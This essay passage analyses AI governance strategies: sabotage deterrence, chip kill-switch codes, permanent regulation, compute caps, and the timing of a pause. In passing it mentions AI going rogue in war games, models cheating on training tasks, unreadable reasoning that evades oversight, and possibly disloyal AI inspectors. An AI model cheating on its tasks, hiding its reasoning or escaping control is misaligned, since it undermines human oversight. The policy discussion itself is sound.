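A state that doesn't trust treaties could threaten to sabotage its rivals instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would expect them to disrupt its project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres.

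Deterrence undermines premise 1, that a governance-first plan needs working policy analysis, verification and enforcement. A state that relies on deterrence doesn't have to agree on rules with its rival or prove a violation to anyone else. Its intelligence service only has to convince its own leaders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI verifiers might one day check a project without revealing its secrets, but they treat this as speculative, and the threat of sabotage can work without AI verifiers.

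Somebody still has to recognise a dangerous project, and a mistaken attack does much more damage than a brief mistaken shutdown. If attacking a harmless project would do half as much damage as missing a dangerous one, the formula for emergency stops implies that leaders should be more than 33% sure before they attack. Spies may be able to report that a rival has started a huge training run, but leaders might need the same kind of AI advice that a treaty body would need to judge what the resulting model could do or whether a new method is dangerous.

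Plan A includes a less violent form of deterrence, which Kokotajlo calls mutually assured compute destruction. It applies to data centres that the two countries build after the deal. Their chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working if the code didn't arrive. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad near its rival, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could then seize them without attacking the other's home territory, and the staff would probably destroy the chips first. A country could withhold a code without relying on AI judgement, though it might rely on AI to decide when to do so.

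Kokotajlo gives the example of a company developing AI that can learn continually on the job, an advance that might also break existing alignment methods. Suppose the company is Chinese, and that China's regulator considers the work safe but the American government doesn't. If the Americans are frightened enough, they destroy the new Chinese data centres and expect to lose their own. Otherwise they negotiate or impose tariffs, and the research may continue. A trusted assessment of the danger would be most useful in doubtful cases like this, but each side may trust only its own experts and AI.

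Kokotajlo's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised another weakness, which the researcher Tom Davidson has pointed out. As a country's economy comes to rely on its data centres, its threat to sacrifice them becomes less believable. If the deal broke down and neither side carried out its threat, both would have far more chips than when they signed the deal, and an intelligence explosion could happen faster than without one. Davidson would rather limit the building of data centres and let software improve. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", though he notes that governments can destroy chips but can't easily make people forget an algorithm.

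Deterrence therefore doesn't depend heavily on trustworthy AI when the danger is obvious and develops slowly, but it depends on it much more if the danger is ambiguous or grows within weeks.

### Regulating superhuman AI permanently

Permanent regulation is the approach least able to avoid depending on trustworthy AI. Alexander says that none of Plan A's control mechanisms would work on a true superintelligence, so a government couldn't start with an AI it only modestly trusted and rely on confinement to make up for the missing trust.

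Plan A accepts this and puts alignment before permanent regulation. Once people are very certain that AI is fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" themselves. A president would still make everyday decisions, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AI would not have to build superintelligence straight away. If it advised waiting until 2100 to be sure of the result, Alexander thinks people should wait.

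Carl Shulman reaches a similar conclusion about armies and police in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, a country that kept AI out of its army and police would more or less be disarming. He hopes that states will disarm and ban war, but warns that a ban would need a system to stop every attempt to break it. Otherwise, he wants several political factions to audit the principles that guide security AIs, and a large supermajority to approve them. He compares this with American election supervisors, who represent both main parties because a referee from one party would not be credible.

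A government could still refuse to hand over its decisions. This is another objection to premise 2, and it has some force because people could keep many of the functions in an AI treaty. But a government that refuses may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Alexander illustrates how quickly a gap could open. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years, assuming they started equal ((2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3).

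States could agree to hold back together. In Plan A they limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots, which inspectors can count. Inspectors would find it much harder to check how much authority each government gives its AI. A state could promise that generals would make all its military decisions, then let them approve whatever an AI recommended, and its rivals would see no difference.

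The argument therefore holds almost entirely against permanent regulation of superhuman AI, with the correction that alignment alone wouldn't be enough. A government could avoid the problem by keeping superhuman AI out of use, but it would then have to enforce a halt.

### Alignment needs governance too

Defenders of governance-first plans can reply to their critics that building trustworthy AI also depends on governance. Kokotajlo thinks that solving alignment will take much longer than a few months and that competition won't allow that much time. For example, companies probably train their models on some tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, and they don't clean the data thoroughly because they are racing one another. Safer designs may also cost more. He imagines that AI with unreadable reasoning might be five times as efficient as AI that reasons in words. A company that chose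 the readable kind would then fall far behind unless a rule made its competitors do the same.

This reply is an objection only to the idea that people can avoid the dependence by choosing an alignment-first plan, not to any of the premises. It may even make things look worse, since governments would need aligned AI to run a slowdown and a slowdown to get aligned AI. They can escape this circle if the first rules are simple enough to enforce with little AI.

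Kokotajlo tentatively suggests a rule of this kind, under which the United States would require leading AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks about half may go to research and training now, in which case the rule would cut that share by about 60%. He guesses that progress would slow by 25% to 50%, and thinks officials could roughly check compliance without much expertise. They would have to make sure a company didn't count its own research agents as customers, which may become harder as those agents do more of the work.

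### When to pause

Shulman's view of when to pause makes the dependence harder to avoid. He told 80,000 Hours that a pause is "much more impactful later on", when AI can automate its own improvement. A pause then might give developers two years instead of two months to make dangerous systems safe, and clear evidence of what AI could do would create more political support for it. He worries that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would use up the chance to pause later, when it would matter more.

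But a late pause would come when AI was hardest to supervise by hand, and when governments had the strongest reasons to doubt whether their AI inspectors were loyal. They could enforce an early pause mainly with people and simple software. Governments that plan to pause late might also wait too long. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the war games his team has run, about 100 so far, the United States and China quite often agree to a global shutdown, but usually too late, for example because a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue.

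Governments can reduce this conflict by preparing early for a pause they may not need until later, and they don't need aligned AI for this preparation. Kokotajlo wants them to pay for verification devices now and to track chips. He points out that smuggling could ruin a deal both sides wanted, because China can't prove that it has declared all its chips if it doesn't know where the smuggled ones are. Alexander estimates that technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, and verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

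### Building AI for governance early

Other writers accept that governments will need AI and want developers to build the useful kinds sooner. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that people can influence which AI applications arrive first. They want to speed up tools for forecasting, negotiation and verification, and think that even a small head start over more dangerous applications could be crucial. In Holden Karnofsky's scenario, AI is also used to monitor and restrain dangerous projects, but only after developers have reason to trust it.

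People who take this approach treat premises 2 and 3 as a to-do list. If governing advanced AI requires trustworthy AI, they would rather find out early which tools deserve trust than choose one in a crisis. A governance-first plan needs this work as much as an alignment-first plan does, and the two camps could fund it together.

Building tools early doesn't ensure that governments will choose honest ones. Shulman describes a ruling party that scores its members' loyalty and trains an AI to raise the scores. Its future leaders could come to believe whatever the AI taught them and make worse decisions as a result. He thinks developers could at least refuse to supply their most powerful models for such purposes, and his best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

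Some AI tools would be useful long before anyone could show they were aligned. If an AI drafts a compromise between two governments, each side's lawyers can read the draft and reject it. An AI that decides whether a laboratory's research is dangerous is much harder to check, so starting early would help most with that kind of tool. Governments could then spend several years testing it on old projects and planted violations before a treaty depended on it.
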